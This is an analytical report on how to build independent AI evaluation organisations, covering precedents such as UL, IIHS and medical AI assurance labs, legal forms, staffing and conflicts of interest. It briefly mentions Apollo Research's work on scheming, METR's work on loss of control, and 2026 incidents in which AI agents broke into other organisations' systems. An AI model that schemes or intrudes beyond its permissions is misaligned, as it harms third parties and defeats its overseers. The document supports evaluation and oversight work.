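Fire insurers helped establish UL, originally Underwriters Laboratories, in the 1890s, when electric wiring was causing building fires. Today manufacturers choose the laboratory and pay for the test. UL also writes many of the safety standards, and its inspectors return to the factory to check that the product has not changed. The US workplace safety agency approves UL and its competitors to certify products for workplaces. Manufacturers accept the fees and inspections because shops and building inspectors often insist on a certification mark.

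The number of fires UL has prevented is hard to estimate because nobody can observe the same market without it. Issuer-pays seems less dangerous here than in credit ratings, because the standard is written down and a competing laboratory can repeat the test, for example by checking whether an electric heater gets hotter than the limit. The factory visits suggest that an AI evaluation result should apply only to the version that the evaluator tested, and that somebody should check that customers are getting that version.

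American car insurers, which save money when cars protect people better, have funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) since 1959. It takes no money from manufacturers. It buys most of its test cars from dealers, crashes them and publishes the ratings, so a manufacturer cannot refuse a test or suppress a result. No official body supervises the IIHS, but outsiders can compare its ratings with what happens on the road. In its own research, drivers of cars with the best rating in its original frontal crash test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the worst rating.

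Manufacturers also learned to design for the test. In 2012 the IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and many manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating on the driver's side, and only one would have earned that rating on both. The IIHS could add a passenger-side test because it didn't need anyone's permission, and AI evaluators should want the same freedom.

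An AI evaluator can copy this approach for models that anyone can download or pay to use, but not for unreleased models. It also lacks decades of accident records to check whether a good score means that people are safer.

### Research with two opposed funders

The Health Effects Institute in Boston studies how air pollution affects health. Since 1980, its core funding has traditionally come in equal shares from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the makers of cars and engines. One committee chooses the studies and the scientists. A second committee, which has no part in those choices, reviews the results. The institute publishes the results with the second committee's comments, whether or not the funders like the findings.

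The institute's best-known work settled a dispute over confidential data. In the 1990s the agency based new pollution limits partly on two large studies that linked fine particles to earlier deaths. Industry groups and some members of Congress demanded the raw data, which the researchers had promised participants they would keep private. The institute obtained access for an independent team, which spent about three years reanalysing both studies and confirmed their main findings in 2000. Industry could not easily dismiss these findings because it had paid for half of the institute's work.

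AI evaluators face a similar problem when a developer will not let them publish their evidence. A second team with access to the same confidential material could at least say whether it reached the same conclusion, but three years would be far too long for that check. The arrangement also depends on funders whose interests conflict, and a government that wants its country's AI companies to win a race may do little to offset their influence.

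### Assurance laboratories for medical AI

The United States has already tried to build a network of independent testers for medical AI. *A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (2024) proposed a partnership between government and private organisations to test medical AI and share reports on its performance. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies, promoted the idea. The laboratories would evaluate a model before, during and after its introduction in hospitals. CHAI described them as separate from any government regulatory process and hoped for about 30 across the country.

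Critics objected to who would do the testing. Several of the universities that seemed natural hosts were developing medical AI themselves. Reader (2024) quotes Julie Yoo, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, who warned that reviewers might be judging products that compete directly with those from their own incubators. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four Republican members of Congress made a similar complaint about fee-charging laboratories run by companies that compete with those they test. The members feared that large companies would use the system to keep smaller ones out.

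CHAI had also not settled who its laboratories' customers would be or who would pay. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* describes a meeting in October 2024 where about 80 people were still asking both questions. Meanwhile, CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, was telling reporters that two laboratories would be running by the end of the year.

Anderson now says CHAI abandoned the plan early in 2025, though it announced no change until June. He calls the idea a mistake. CHAI had assumed hospitals wanted help before buying AI, but they cared more about monitoring it afterwards. One well-funded hospital was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models. Just before the announcement, CHAI had certified a partnership between the company BeeKeeperAI and two medical schools. The partnership could test models on nationally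 representative data but could not check how they would work in a particular hospital, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms*.

In October 2025 senior health officials in the Trump administration publicly attacked CHAI for acting like a regulator. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the deputy health secretary called it a potential "cartel", and Microsoft and Amazon left. CHAI had already dropped the laboratories, so the attack cannot have ended them. The change of government had removed their main political supporters months earlier, but by then nobody had found a customer who would pay for them.

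Other organisations have since entered the field, often with a more modest aim. *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026) describes a certification from the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations* (Pennic, 2026) reports that URAC, another accreditor, gave its first health AI accreditations to three companies in August. Such programmes deal largely with how an organisation governs its AI, which is easier to check than whether a model helps patients. The American Heart Association is working on a laboratory that is closer to the original idea but will test AI only for heart disease and related conditions.

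In December 2026 Anderson told Hughes (2026, *CHAI's CEO on how state AI sandboxes could fill the evidence gap*) that the biggest obstacle for medical AI is still proving that it works. The need for evidence did not create paying customers for it, so the founder of an evaluation organisation should know who will pay before promising an opening date.

### How AI differs

| Body | Who pays | Who picks the assessor | Who checks the assessor | Record |
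|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract research organisations | Drug company | Drug company | Drug regulators | Useful and widely used, with some serious fraud |
| J-PAL and IDinsight | Donors, governments, charities | Review boards or clients | Journal referees, users of published data | Strong evidence, but slow for AI |
| Gujarat auditors, old system | Factory | Factory | State regulator, weakly | Widespread false reports |
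| Gujarat auditors, new system | Central pool | Chance | Engineering colleges | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance |
| Credit rating agencies before 2008 | Bond issuer | Bond issuer | SEC, weakly | Failed badly on mortgage securities |
| Financial auditors | Audited company | Its audit committee | PCAOB | Fewer deficiencies, for disputed reasons |
| UL | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Workplace safety agency | Long-lasting, but hard to measure |
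| IIHS | Insurers | Nobody; it chooses the cars | Outsiders with crash data | Better ratings go with fewer deaths |
| Health Effects Institute | Government and vehicle makers | Research committee | Separate review committee | Settled a major dispute, slowly |
| Medical AI laboratories | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Abandoned in 2025 |

Most of these bodies assess things that change slowly. A car model stays much the same for several years and last year's accounts do not change at all, but a developer can alter an AI system at any time. Brundage and colleagues say that an audit conclusion about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list its assumptions and to expire automatically if any of them stops being true. Kalkar and colleagues would also limit each finding to a particular version and use. A UL-style certificate that customers can rely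 on for years would therefore suit very few AI systems.

The older bodies also had definite standards to measure against. Gujarat's auditors had a legal limit for each pollutant, and financial auditors have extensive accounting rules. Cotra pointed out that AI evaluators lack such a standard for loss of control. CGD's *Cutting Through the Noise* finds no consensus on what a good evaluation looks like even in global development, where the questions are usually simpler.

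Without a standard, an honest evaluator and a lenient one can reach different conclusions and both defend them, which makes rechecks and accuracy payments less effective. A funder could still use these tools for the parts of a study that others can repeat, such as benchmark runs, the scoring of laboratory samples and the timing of human experts. For the rest, a second team could examine the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusion, and the funder could publish both conclusions.

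## Choosing a legal form and a programme of work

AI evaluators in late 2026 include charities, venture-backed companies, part of a global consultancy and offices inside two governments. An organisation's legal form largely determines who can pay for its work and what it can offer staff. It also affects which studies the organisation can run credibly.

### Research nonprofits

A nonprofit can run a surplus, but it has no owners to pay it to. This form suits studies that are useful to many people but not profitable, and it removes one reason to please a developer. But a nonprofit usually depends on donors, and it cannot offer shares to recruits whom AI companies also want to hire.

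METR now studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It began by measuring what agents could do, and later added research on whether they might do things nobody intended and whether anyone would notice and stop them. It has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, but takes no money from AI companies. It has 32 technical and operations staff, not counting its leaders and policy staff.

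Active Site, formerly Panoplia Laboratories, is a much smaller nonprofit that measures what frontier AI can do in synthetic biology. Its paper *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes plans to repeat its 2025 trial and possible extensions of the method to PhD students, chemical synthesis and AI tools built for biologists. The trial took place in laboratories at the two lowest of the four biosafety levels, so a study that required a dangerous virus would have to take place elsewhere.

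SecureBio, which the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt co-founded, tests the biological abilities of AI models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It is part of a group that won a three-year contract to help the European Commission assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from AI. SecureBio keeps some of its test questions entirely private and compares models' scores on them with their scores on questions it has shared. A much higher score on the shared questions would suggest that a model had trained on them. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs but rejects any payment that depends on the result. It reserves the right to decline an evaluation if the developer does too little to stop others misusing the tests.

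Epoch AI, founded in 2022, mostly measures the field as a whole, including the cost of AI, the computing power developers use and models' benchmark scores. It leaves most judgements about individual companies' safeguards to others. Its experience with FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems, shows that a nonprofit can still have commercial ties. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems, but many of the mathematicians who wrote them learned this only after finishing. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open.

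A founder can start under an existing nonprofit instead of setting up a new charity immediately. METR began as a team inside another nonprofit, and Apollo Research spent about two and a half years under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that receives a project's donations and handles its payroll and accounts. This lets a study start quickly, but the sponsor is legally responsible for the work, so it may hesitate to host a laboratory trial. A charity also cannot simply support a project whose founders later want investors.

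### An institute that develops audits

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is also a nonprofit, but it is mainly a think tank rather than a testing organisation. According to Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI*, it works out how outsiders could audit frontier developers and tries to persuade companies and governments to adopt the practice. It had seven staff when it launched in January 2026. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would fund 14 staff for two years. The full amount would come to about $460,000 per person per year. AVERI plans only a few pilots to show that new methods work, and does not want to become a large auditing business.

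One of these pilots, which involved Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026, addressed a problem that Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. An evaluator that tests a model through the developer's interface has to reveal the questions, which the developer could use to improve later scores. If the evaluator instead runs the model on its own computers, the developer has to hand over the model's weights, which are among its most valuable secrets.

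AVERI and Google DeepMind used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. Both sides first approved the code that would run there, and the hardware certified that the code had not been replaced. The encrypted questions and model weights were then loaded into the enclave. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

The pilot was much narrower than an audit of Google DeepMind. It tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a year-old model that Google built to be fast and cheap. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. The public therefore learned that the method can work, but not whether the model was safe. AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of Google's code and Google's own services helped to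 verify the enclave.

The extra computing cost was under 5%. Most of the expense came from negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code, so even a highly technical evaluation method depends on people who are good at research operations.

### Companies

In January Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against the owners' profits. Demand for its tests had grown quickly, and it expected to have trouble meeting that demand as a nonprofit. The new company raised money from investors and bought the intellectual property it needed from the old nonprofit, at a price set by an outside valuation firm.

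Apollo Research was founded in 2023 to study scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals that its developers do not share. Its *About Apollo* lists a test of OpenAI's o1 model before the model's release in 2024 and evaluations for all the major developers in 2025. According to *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026), the company's research has since moved from testing for scheming towards explaining how it arises. In May, the company had three people in a new San Francisco office and hoped to have at least ten by the end of the year.

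Apollo Research also sells Watcher, a tool that monitors AI coding agents, and is looking for customers among the companies that build or use the most advanced agents. These may include companies whose models it evaluates. It keeps the product team separate from its researchers, and reserves one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first. The board will have a second such director if it grows to six. These directors can object to a decision but cannot outvote the others.

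Irregular, the cybersecurity specialist (called Pattern Labs until 2025), is venture-backed and can offer security engineers the salaries and shares they would expect elsewhere in the industry. Its main customers are AI developers, so it probably has less freedom than a donor-funded body to publish findings those developers dislike.

A consultancy can put far more people on a job. Accenture agreed in January 2026 to buy Faculty, a London AI company that had already worked for the British government on AI safety. Kalkar and colleagues describe Accenture's newer practice with Anthropic as full-service. Accenture has lawyers, security-cleared staff and offices in many countries, which a small nonprofit would take years to assemble. But in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to bring Claude to large companies. Accenture is too big to depend on Anthropic financially, but it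 has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation. A commissioner should ask how it keeps evaluation work separate from that business.

### State institutes

Governments can give their evaluators classified information, and public funding makes those evaluators independent of AI companies. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, when the government said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. AISI tests models and studies safeguards but has no power to regulate developers. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year, which made it one of the largest evaluation organisations in the world.

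The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests American and Chinese models, mainly for risks to national security, and works with developers through voluntary agreements. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*, published by Granted AI, a commercial website about grants, puts CAISI's operating budget at $10 million for fiscal year 2026, the same as in the previous two years. Five trials like Active Site's would cost nearly that much.

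CAISI also began as a safety institute, and the Trump administration renamed it four months after Britain renamed its own. Even if a state institute has secure funding, a new minister may want it to study something else.

### The Oxford framework

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, offer a way to match the organisation to the job. Their framework comes from a workshop involving the University of Oxford and describes four routes:

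- A state institute develops the evaluation itself. This protects classified information and keeps companies at a distance, but it is expensive and does little to help other evaluators grow.
- A state institute works with experts under contract. It gets specialist knowledge and can still supervise the work closely, at the price of more coordination.
- Governments, foundations or AI companies give grants to outside organisations. Several teams can then try different approaches and repeat one another's work, but the funder has less control over quality.
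- An AI company develops the evaluation. It has the expertise and the model, and also an interest in a good result.

The authors say there are nine criteria for choosing among these routes but list only eight. Their worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how standardised the method is, which may explain the difference. The table below applies the eight listed criteria to a laboratory trial with novices, like Active Site's, and to a trial of an AI tutor in schools.

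| Criterion | Biology trial | AI tutor trial |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the subject | Virology and laboratory safety | Teaching, school tests and child protection |
| Sensitive information | Mostly unclassified, but some findings may be unsafe to publish | Pupils' records |
| Urgency | High, because benchmarks can no longer rule out the risk | Moderate, though the product may change within a school year |
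| Incentive to prevent harm | Weak for a developer, since most victims would be strangers | Stronger, since schools and parents want pupils to learn |
| Access to the model | A version without the usual filters | The ordinary product, preferably unchanged throughout |
| Cost | $1.9 million for Active Site's trial | Usually much less if the schools already use the tutor |
| Skill in the method | Running a laboratory trial | Randomising pupils, classes or schools |
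| Ease of checking | Moderate, since few teams could repeat it | High, since the tests and methods are well established |

A commissioner first uses the criteria to identify who could do the job, then looks for the candidate that is independent enough, given how much harm is at stake, and would produce a working evaluation fastest. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the commissioner should ask whether a public body would notice a bad evaluation, and how soon.

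A nonprofit with a laboratory or a government laboratory could clearly run the biology trial. An AI company could hire a laboratory but would have a strong interest in the result. Thurnherr and colleagues consider a similar case, a human uplift study that uses unclassified information, and recommend that governments fund several outside organisations. Governments might also require AI companies to develop evaluations that others can check.

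They assume such a study would be relatively cheap to develop because it involves no long technical process. Active Site's year of preparation suggests that this is wrong for laboratory work, though it may be true of a written exercise. At nearly $2 million a trial, few governments will fund several teams at once. It would be more realistic to fund one experienced nonprofit, have government scientists advise on what is safe to publish, and pay a second laboratory to repeat the most important results.

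A government should run the study itself when the work requires classified information or the results would help an attacker. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a government-run pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Employees with no laboratory experience had to put a piece of DNA into bacteria, get the bacteria to produce a small protein fragment and have a chemical test confirm it. A laboratory that recruits its own employees avoids much of the trouble that Active Site had finding participants, and some employees may already have security clearance. But people who work at a nuclear weapons laboratory may follow technical instructions better than most novices, so the results may not apply to the public.

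Many more organisations could run the AI tutor study, including university education departments, development evaluators such as IDinsight and the company that sells the tutor. The company may well be the fastest, since it already has customers and usage data, but a university is almost as quick and has less to gain from a flattering result. For example, May and Van Horne at the University of Delaware ran the first large RCT of Dysolve, an AI reading program, with the weakest readers in grades 3 to 8 (*Results from a Randomized Trial of the Dysolve Program*, 2025).

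An education authority could therefore pay a university to run the tutor trial, while the company supplies the software and its usage records. If the university does a poor job, other researchers can find out by reanalysing the test scores. METR or AISI would add little, because neither specialises in schools and both would have to take staff away from work that few others can do.

The framework is less helpful when its criteria conflict, as when the fastest candidate is also the least independent. It does not weight the criteria and is, by its own account, not detailed enough to settle every case. It also covers only who should develop an evaluation, whereas a commissioner usually has to choose who will run it as well. In a trial with human participants, the same organisation will often do both, because the developer has to pilot the tasks on people to find out whether they work.

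### One broad body or several specialised ones

Some skills in an evaluation organisation are useful on almost any project. A lawyer who has negotiated access to one unreleased model can do it again for another, and a coordinator who knows how to get a protocol through an ethics board can help with both biology and education studies. A broad organisation can move these people between projects when a funder drops out, and it is better placed to notice risks that arise from several parts of a company together. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor who tests one component on its own may draw the wrong conclusion about the whole.

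Scientific equipment and expertise are harder to share across fields. A wet laboratory is no use for testing whether a model can break into a network, and a good virologist may be a poor judge of a mathematics benchmark. Specialist organisations also find it easier to build a reputation, and one organisation's bad year need not damage work in other fields.

Specialist organisations often work together on a single study. In the Gemini pilot, OpenMined supplied the software and Google supplied the model and computers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI ran one evaluation with questions from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another with its own questions. For Active Site's trial, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts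 and 17 virologists, which left Active Site free to concentrate on the laboratory work.

SecureBio's European contract has a more permanent structure. FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, leads the group, which also includes GovAI and SaferAI. SecureBio supplies existing biology tests, develops new ones, compares models with human experts and builds the systems that run the evaluations. The Commission gets a wide range of expertise without creating a single organisation that has all of it.

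Such arrangements take a lot of coordination, including legal work in the case of the Gemini pilot. A partnership is probably worth the effort when the partners will work together for years, or when one of them has something the others cannot easily buy. Brundage told Kahn that "dream teams" could mix people from auditing firms, cybersecurity companies, AI safety nonprofits and universities, but someone would have to manage them.

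A new organisation should usually start with one kind of study and get good at it. It can then add work that uses most of the same people and equipment. Active Site could move from virology techniques to chemical synthesis fairly easily, since it would still be supervising novices in a laboratory. To run studies of AI tutors, it would need new scientists, new partners and a different kind of ethics approval, and it could reuse little except its office staff.

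### Testing models or studying systems in use

A model test is efficient because one result can inform everyone who uses the model. Its weakness is that people usually use the model through a product with its own instructions, data and software, often at work under a manager's rules, and any of these can make the model safer or more dangerous.

NIST has been developing a method that covers both. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications for three purposes, including meal planning and discussing television without giving away the plot. NIST tested the applications at three levels: model testing to check whether an application could do what its developer said, red-teaming to look for ways to make it fail, and field testing to examine its good and bad effects on people who used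 it normally.

The pilot tested low-stakes applications in artificial conditions, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would work in a hospital or a bank. NIST published a planning manual in September 2026, which should make the method easier for other organisations to try. Field tests will always take longer than model tests because they require recruiting users.

### Which risks to cover

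Kalkar and colleagues think the field leans too far towards catastrophic risks and tests of frontier models. They write about independent verification organisations (IVOs), which a government would license to check AI systems against set criteria. Most plans for IVOs concern a few frontier developers, but thousands of other organisations use AI to make decisions about people, and little work has gone into checking how they use it.

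They would look at how a system is used to decide whether it needs an independent check. The same model might sort job applications in one company and draft emails in another, and only the first use may call for an outside evaluator. All four authors belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and a wider remit could bring more work to bodies like it, but that interest does not make their argument wrong.

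People who put catastrophic risks first can reply that these risks most need outside checks. A hospital that buys a bad diagnostic tool has a reason to find out and may be able to stop using it. Buyers have no similar reason to test whether a model helps strangers make weapons, and it is unacceptable to wait for accidents to find out. Thurnherr and colleagues likewise want public bodies to play a bigger part when the harm is serious and private evaluators lack the incentive to prevent it.

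In an essay summarised by MINT Research, Apollo Research argues that developers already look hard for faults that make their products worse, and that they know their own systems better than any outsider. Outsiders are therefore most useful where a developer has little commercial reason to look, as with scheming. A survey cited by Kalkar and colleagues gives this view some support, as its respondents thought IVOs most useful where harm would be severe or hard to reverse, or where existing oversight was too weak.

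The reply is strong for risks like engineered pandemics, but it does not justify ignoring everyday uses. A job applicant rejected by a faulty system did not choose it and cannot see how it treated everyone else. Here too, those who could fix the problem have little reason to look for it, and the employer may not notice it because it never finds out how well the rejected applicants would have done.

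The two sides also have more in common than the dispute suggests. Brundage and colleagues want audits of frontier developers to cover AI addiction and encouragement of self-harm as well as cyberattacks and model theft. In the 2026 incidents, AI agents broke into the systems of uninvolved organisations. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they came from the kind of behaviour that people worry about in more capable models.

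A founder should consider both how severe a harm is and who else would discover it. Several well-funded groups already test frontier models for hacking ability. A small team with access to an employer's hiring system, including the applications and decisions, might learn more that nobody else knows.

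## Staffing and securing the organisation

Laboratory trials and model tests need many of the same roles, but in very different numbers. The table gives a plausible split of 12 permanent staff for each kind of organisation. The numbers are illustrative, though those for the model-testing organisation roughly follow METR's published balance of technical and operations staff.

| Role | Laboratory trials | Model testing | Main work |
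|---|---|---|---|
| Study manager | 2 | 1 | Protocol, timetable and budget |
| Recruiter | 2 | 1 | Trial participants, or experts to time on the tasks |
| Ethics and legal lead | 1 | 1 | Ethics approval and consent, or access agreements |
| Laboratory and site staff | 3 | 0 | Supervision, samples, supplies and safety records |
| Test engineers | 1 | 4 | Devices and data systems, or the software that runs the tests |
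| Statistician | 1 | 1 | Sample sizes, randomisation and analysis |
| Subject experts | 1 | 2 | Writing tasks and judging results |
| Security staff | 0.5 | 1.5 | Accounts, monitoring and confidential material |
| Editor | 0.5 | 0.5 | Reports, redactions and corrections |

If the first four rows count as operations, the trial body has eight operations staff and the model tester has three. METR lists seven operations staff, including the director, and 25 technical staff, so operations make up 22% of the two groups. The real share may differ, because METR lists its leaders, policy staff, advisers, research collaborators and specialist partners separately. The job titles also don't distinguish engineers who keep the tests running from researchers. A laboratory trial that used METR's ratio would probably have too few operations staff, so scientists would have to do tasks such as handing out equipment.

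Operations roles are hard to fill partly because each combines skills that people usually learn in different careers. The manager of a trial like Active Site's has to satisfy an ethics board, keep a laboratory supplied and understand why scorers must not know which group a sample came from. Contract research organisations employ people who can do most of this, and teaching them about AI is probably quicker than teaching an AI researcher to run a site.

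Good operations work is also hard to see from outside. Readers of a paper can judge its analysis, but they can't tell who persuaded participants to keep coming back. Candidates therefore have little evidence to show employers, who have trouble telling the good ones from the merely confident. Naming operations staff as authors would help a little, as would references from people who ran sites with them.

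AI agents now do some of the reading that evaluators once needed junior staff to do. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how the Hugging Face investigators kept reaching OpenAI's limit on their use of its models, which OpenAI raised from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and then 400 million. They could not have hired enough people to read that much. But someone still had to check whether the agents' summaries were true, and that takes experienced researchers, who are already scarce.

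### How many people the work needs

METR has put six people inside Anthropic, and Apollo Research is putting six inside OpenAI. Placing a team of six in each of the four companies that METR studied in early 2026 would take 24 people, almost all of METR's technical staff. The AI Evaluator Forum wants each company to host several evaluation organisations, and even two teams per company would take 48 people. The people on these teams would not have much time left to write new tasks or run trials.

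Legislators may soon require more auditing. *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits. A Massachusetts bill would require an annual audit of each company's compliance and an independent evaluation of catastrophic risks about every four months. *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) concludes that there are too few skilled people to staff a system that demanding. Nat Purser of AVERI told Irwin that ongoing auditing was "a really intensive ask", though not an impossible one.

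An August 2026 essay in Fortune takes the opposite view, that technical talent is not what's missing, and points to organisations such as METR. METR's existence shows that skilled evaluators can work outside the developers, but its difficulty in hiring suggests that there aren't enough of them. The essay is more persuasive when it argues that, in the longer term, a legal requirement for outside checks would create steady jobs, and more engineers and auditors would then train for them.

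The shortage could be worst in the first years of a new law, when there is evaluation work to do but not yet enough people to do it. Members of Congress Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin's publication, Transformer, that they are drafting a bill to have the government do some of the evaluations while independent bodies grow. This seems sensible, although government institutes recruit from the same small pool of people.

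### Competing with developers for staff

METR has offered salaries of up to $503,000 a year and still can't find enough researchers, according to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider interview with Beth Barnes. Barnes said METR, which had 35 staff at the time, would ideally be many times larger and could raise the money, but there were not enough people to hire. Governments, companies and religious groups had asked METR for help.

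METR had earlier given donors a somewhat different account, in which fundraising also limited its hiring. It was competing with frontier developers for staff, and pay there was rising so quickly that each new researcher required more donations. Both accounts can be true, because donors have since given METR enough to make competitive offers, and it has found that suitable people are still scarce and many of them decline.

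Money remains a problem for everyone else. Ten people at METR's top salary would cost about $5 million a year, before computing or office space. A year's pay for four would cost slightly more than Active Site's entire trial. A fast-growing developer can also offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary and which a nonprofit can't match. If evaluators respond by outbidding one another, the field will spend more without gaining many people.

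Righetti and Barnes both complain about talent, but Barnes means researchers, whom AI companies also want. Righetti means operations staff, for whom an evaluator competes mostly with hospitals, drug companies and universities. An organisation that runs trials can therefore probably fill most of its posts at ordinary salaries, as long as it can promise work beyond the next study.

Expert judges are expensive in another way, because an evaluator needs them for short periods and needs the very best. In the model that Esposito and Zhang use to explain the scarcity of good benchmarks, the power of a question to tell AI models apart is

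$$d = \phi(\theta - c)(1 - z)$$

where $\theta$ is the question's difficulty, $c$ is the ability of the best models and $z$, between 0 and 1, is how far developers or their models have already been exposed to it. The function $\phi$ peaks when difficulty matches ability. Because the cost of writing a question rises faster and faster with difficulty in this model, ten average virologists may not be able to replace one excellent one.

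If an expert sells a similar question to a developer as training material, $z$ moves towards 1 and the $(1-z)$ term makes the question nearly worthless, however hard it is. An evaluator therefore has to pay experts for secrecy as well as skill, and should ask who else they work for. It probably makes sense to keep one or two specialists on the permanent staff to judge whether the contractors' questions are good, and to hire the rest by the day.

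### Friends, workplaces and outlook

Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on *Going pro?* by Groves, Winecoff and Bogen (2025), describe the pool of qualified evaluators available to hire as small and heavily overlapping with developers' staff and contractors. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (September 2026) of "much cultural or social entanglement" between evaluators and developers' employees. The two groups have many of the same friends and professional contacts, and similar ideas about which risks from AI matter, and the Center fears an intellectual "monoculture".

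METR disclosed, in a passage that Gyges quotes, that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges replies that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces similar links across the AI Evaluator Forum's 12 member organisations. Page Hedley, who runs the member organisation Guidelight, has worked for OpenAI, a university research centre and a philanthropic fund, and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute. Many of the groups grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophic risks from AI. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble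 for trusted AI cops*, reports that some evaluators have been attacked for these links. Bak-Coleman asks how the public would react if former oil company staff, paid by oil investors' charities, were checking BP and Shell.

An evaluator's pending job offer from a developer is more worrying than an old friendship with someone there. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, points out that one evaluator on METR's recent assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The Forum's standard checklist covers only whether staff work for the developer at the same time, so METR could truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman knows about the talks because METR disclosed them, but readers still have to guess whether they affected the work. It would have been better to take the evaluator off the assessment when the talks began.

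A shared outlook is harder to deal with because it can bias even honest evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on forensic science showing that experts' commitments can affect what they notice and which evidence they pursue, even when they mean well. Many people in this circle took up evaluation because they think developers are moving too fast, so their outlook won't necessarily make them lenient. They may be strict about the risks they already worry about and give too little attention to others.

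The usual objection to using outsiders is that few could do the job. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Irwin that hardly anyone is raising the technical and governance questions involved, and that even fewer people can answer them. Someone who has never worked with a frontier model may not know which records to ask for or how to recognise an evasive answer.

This is a good reason to include some insiders on the team, but not to hire only insiders. A statistician, ethics lead or interviewer doesn't need personal contacts at a company like OpenAI. An interviewer from outside the field might learn more by asking questions that insiders consider too obvious to ask.

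Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction. The length matters a great deal in such a young industry. Bak-Coleman notes that the journal PNAS asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months, which in December 2026 reaches back almost to the release of ChatGPT. A 48-month ban would exclude most of the people who have built modern chatbots, while a disclosure rule covering the same period would require only some paperwork. Staffing would be easier with a shorter ban that covered only assessments of a person's former employer.

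### Training and testing evaluators

Certification would help people new to the field show that they can do the work. Kalkar and colleagues propose a "Certified Evaluation Professional" qualification, modelled on those of the International Association of Privacy Professionals. Holders of one of the association's qualifications must renew it every two years. Evaluators could add specialist certificates for a sector or region. Training would also cover professional ethics, as it does in medicine and law. The criteria and institutions for certifying evaluators do not currently exist.

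Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar programme for auditors, with several tiers and specialist endorsements. Tiers would suit a field that needs people quickly, because a newcomer could qualify to run standard benchmarks long before being trusted to judge a developer's case that its model is safe. Starting with a single demanding certificate would worsen the shortage. It might also reproduce the monoculture, since the people who write the first exam will come from the existing circle.

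Unlike an exam of people's knowledge, a proficiency test measures what they can do. Forensic laboratories give their staff samples with known answers, sometimes hidden among ordinary cases so that staff don't know which ones are tests. Kalkar and colleagues would like AI evaluators to be tested in the same way. An evaluator might receive a model secretly trained to misbehave, or a set of transcripts in which a few entries are forged.

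Such tests need more than ten cases. Suppose a good evaluator catches 90% of planted problems, a weak one catches 70%, and the pass mark is nine out of ten. The good evaluator would fail about 26% of the time, and the weak one would pass about 15% of the time. Adding cases would reduce both errors, but each case takes an expert time to prepare and becomes less useful once candidates learn the answer.

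A certificate shows only that someone can use a method properly, and the method may still be wrong. Cotra sees no settled method for evaluating loss of control, so a certificate in that area could give a false impression of precision. It would be better to start by certifying people in tasks that have right answers, such as randomising participants, scoring samples and checking that a test environment is sealed.

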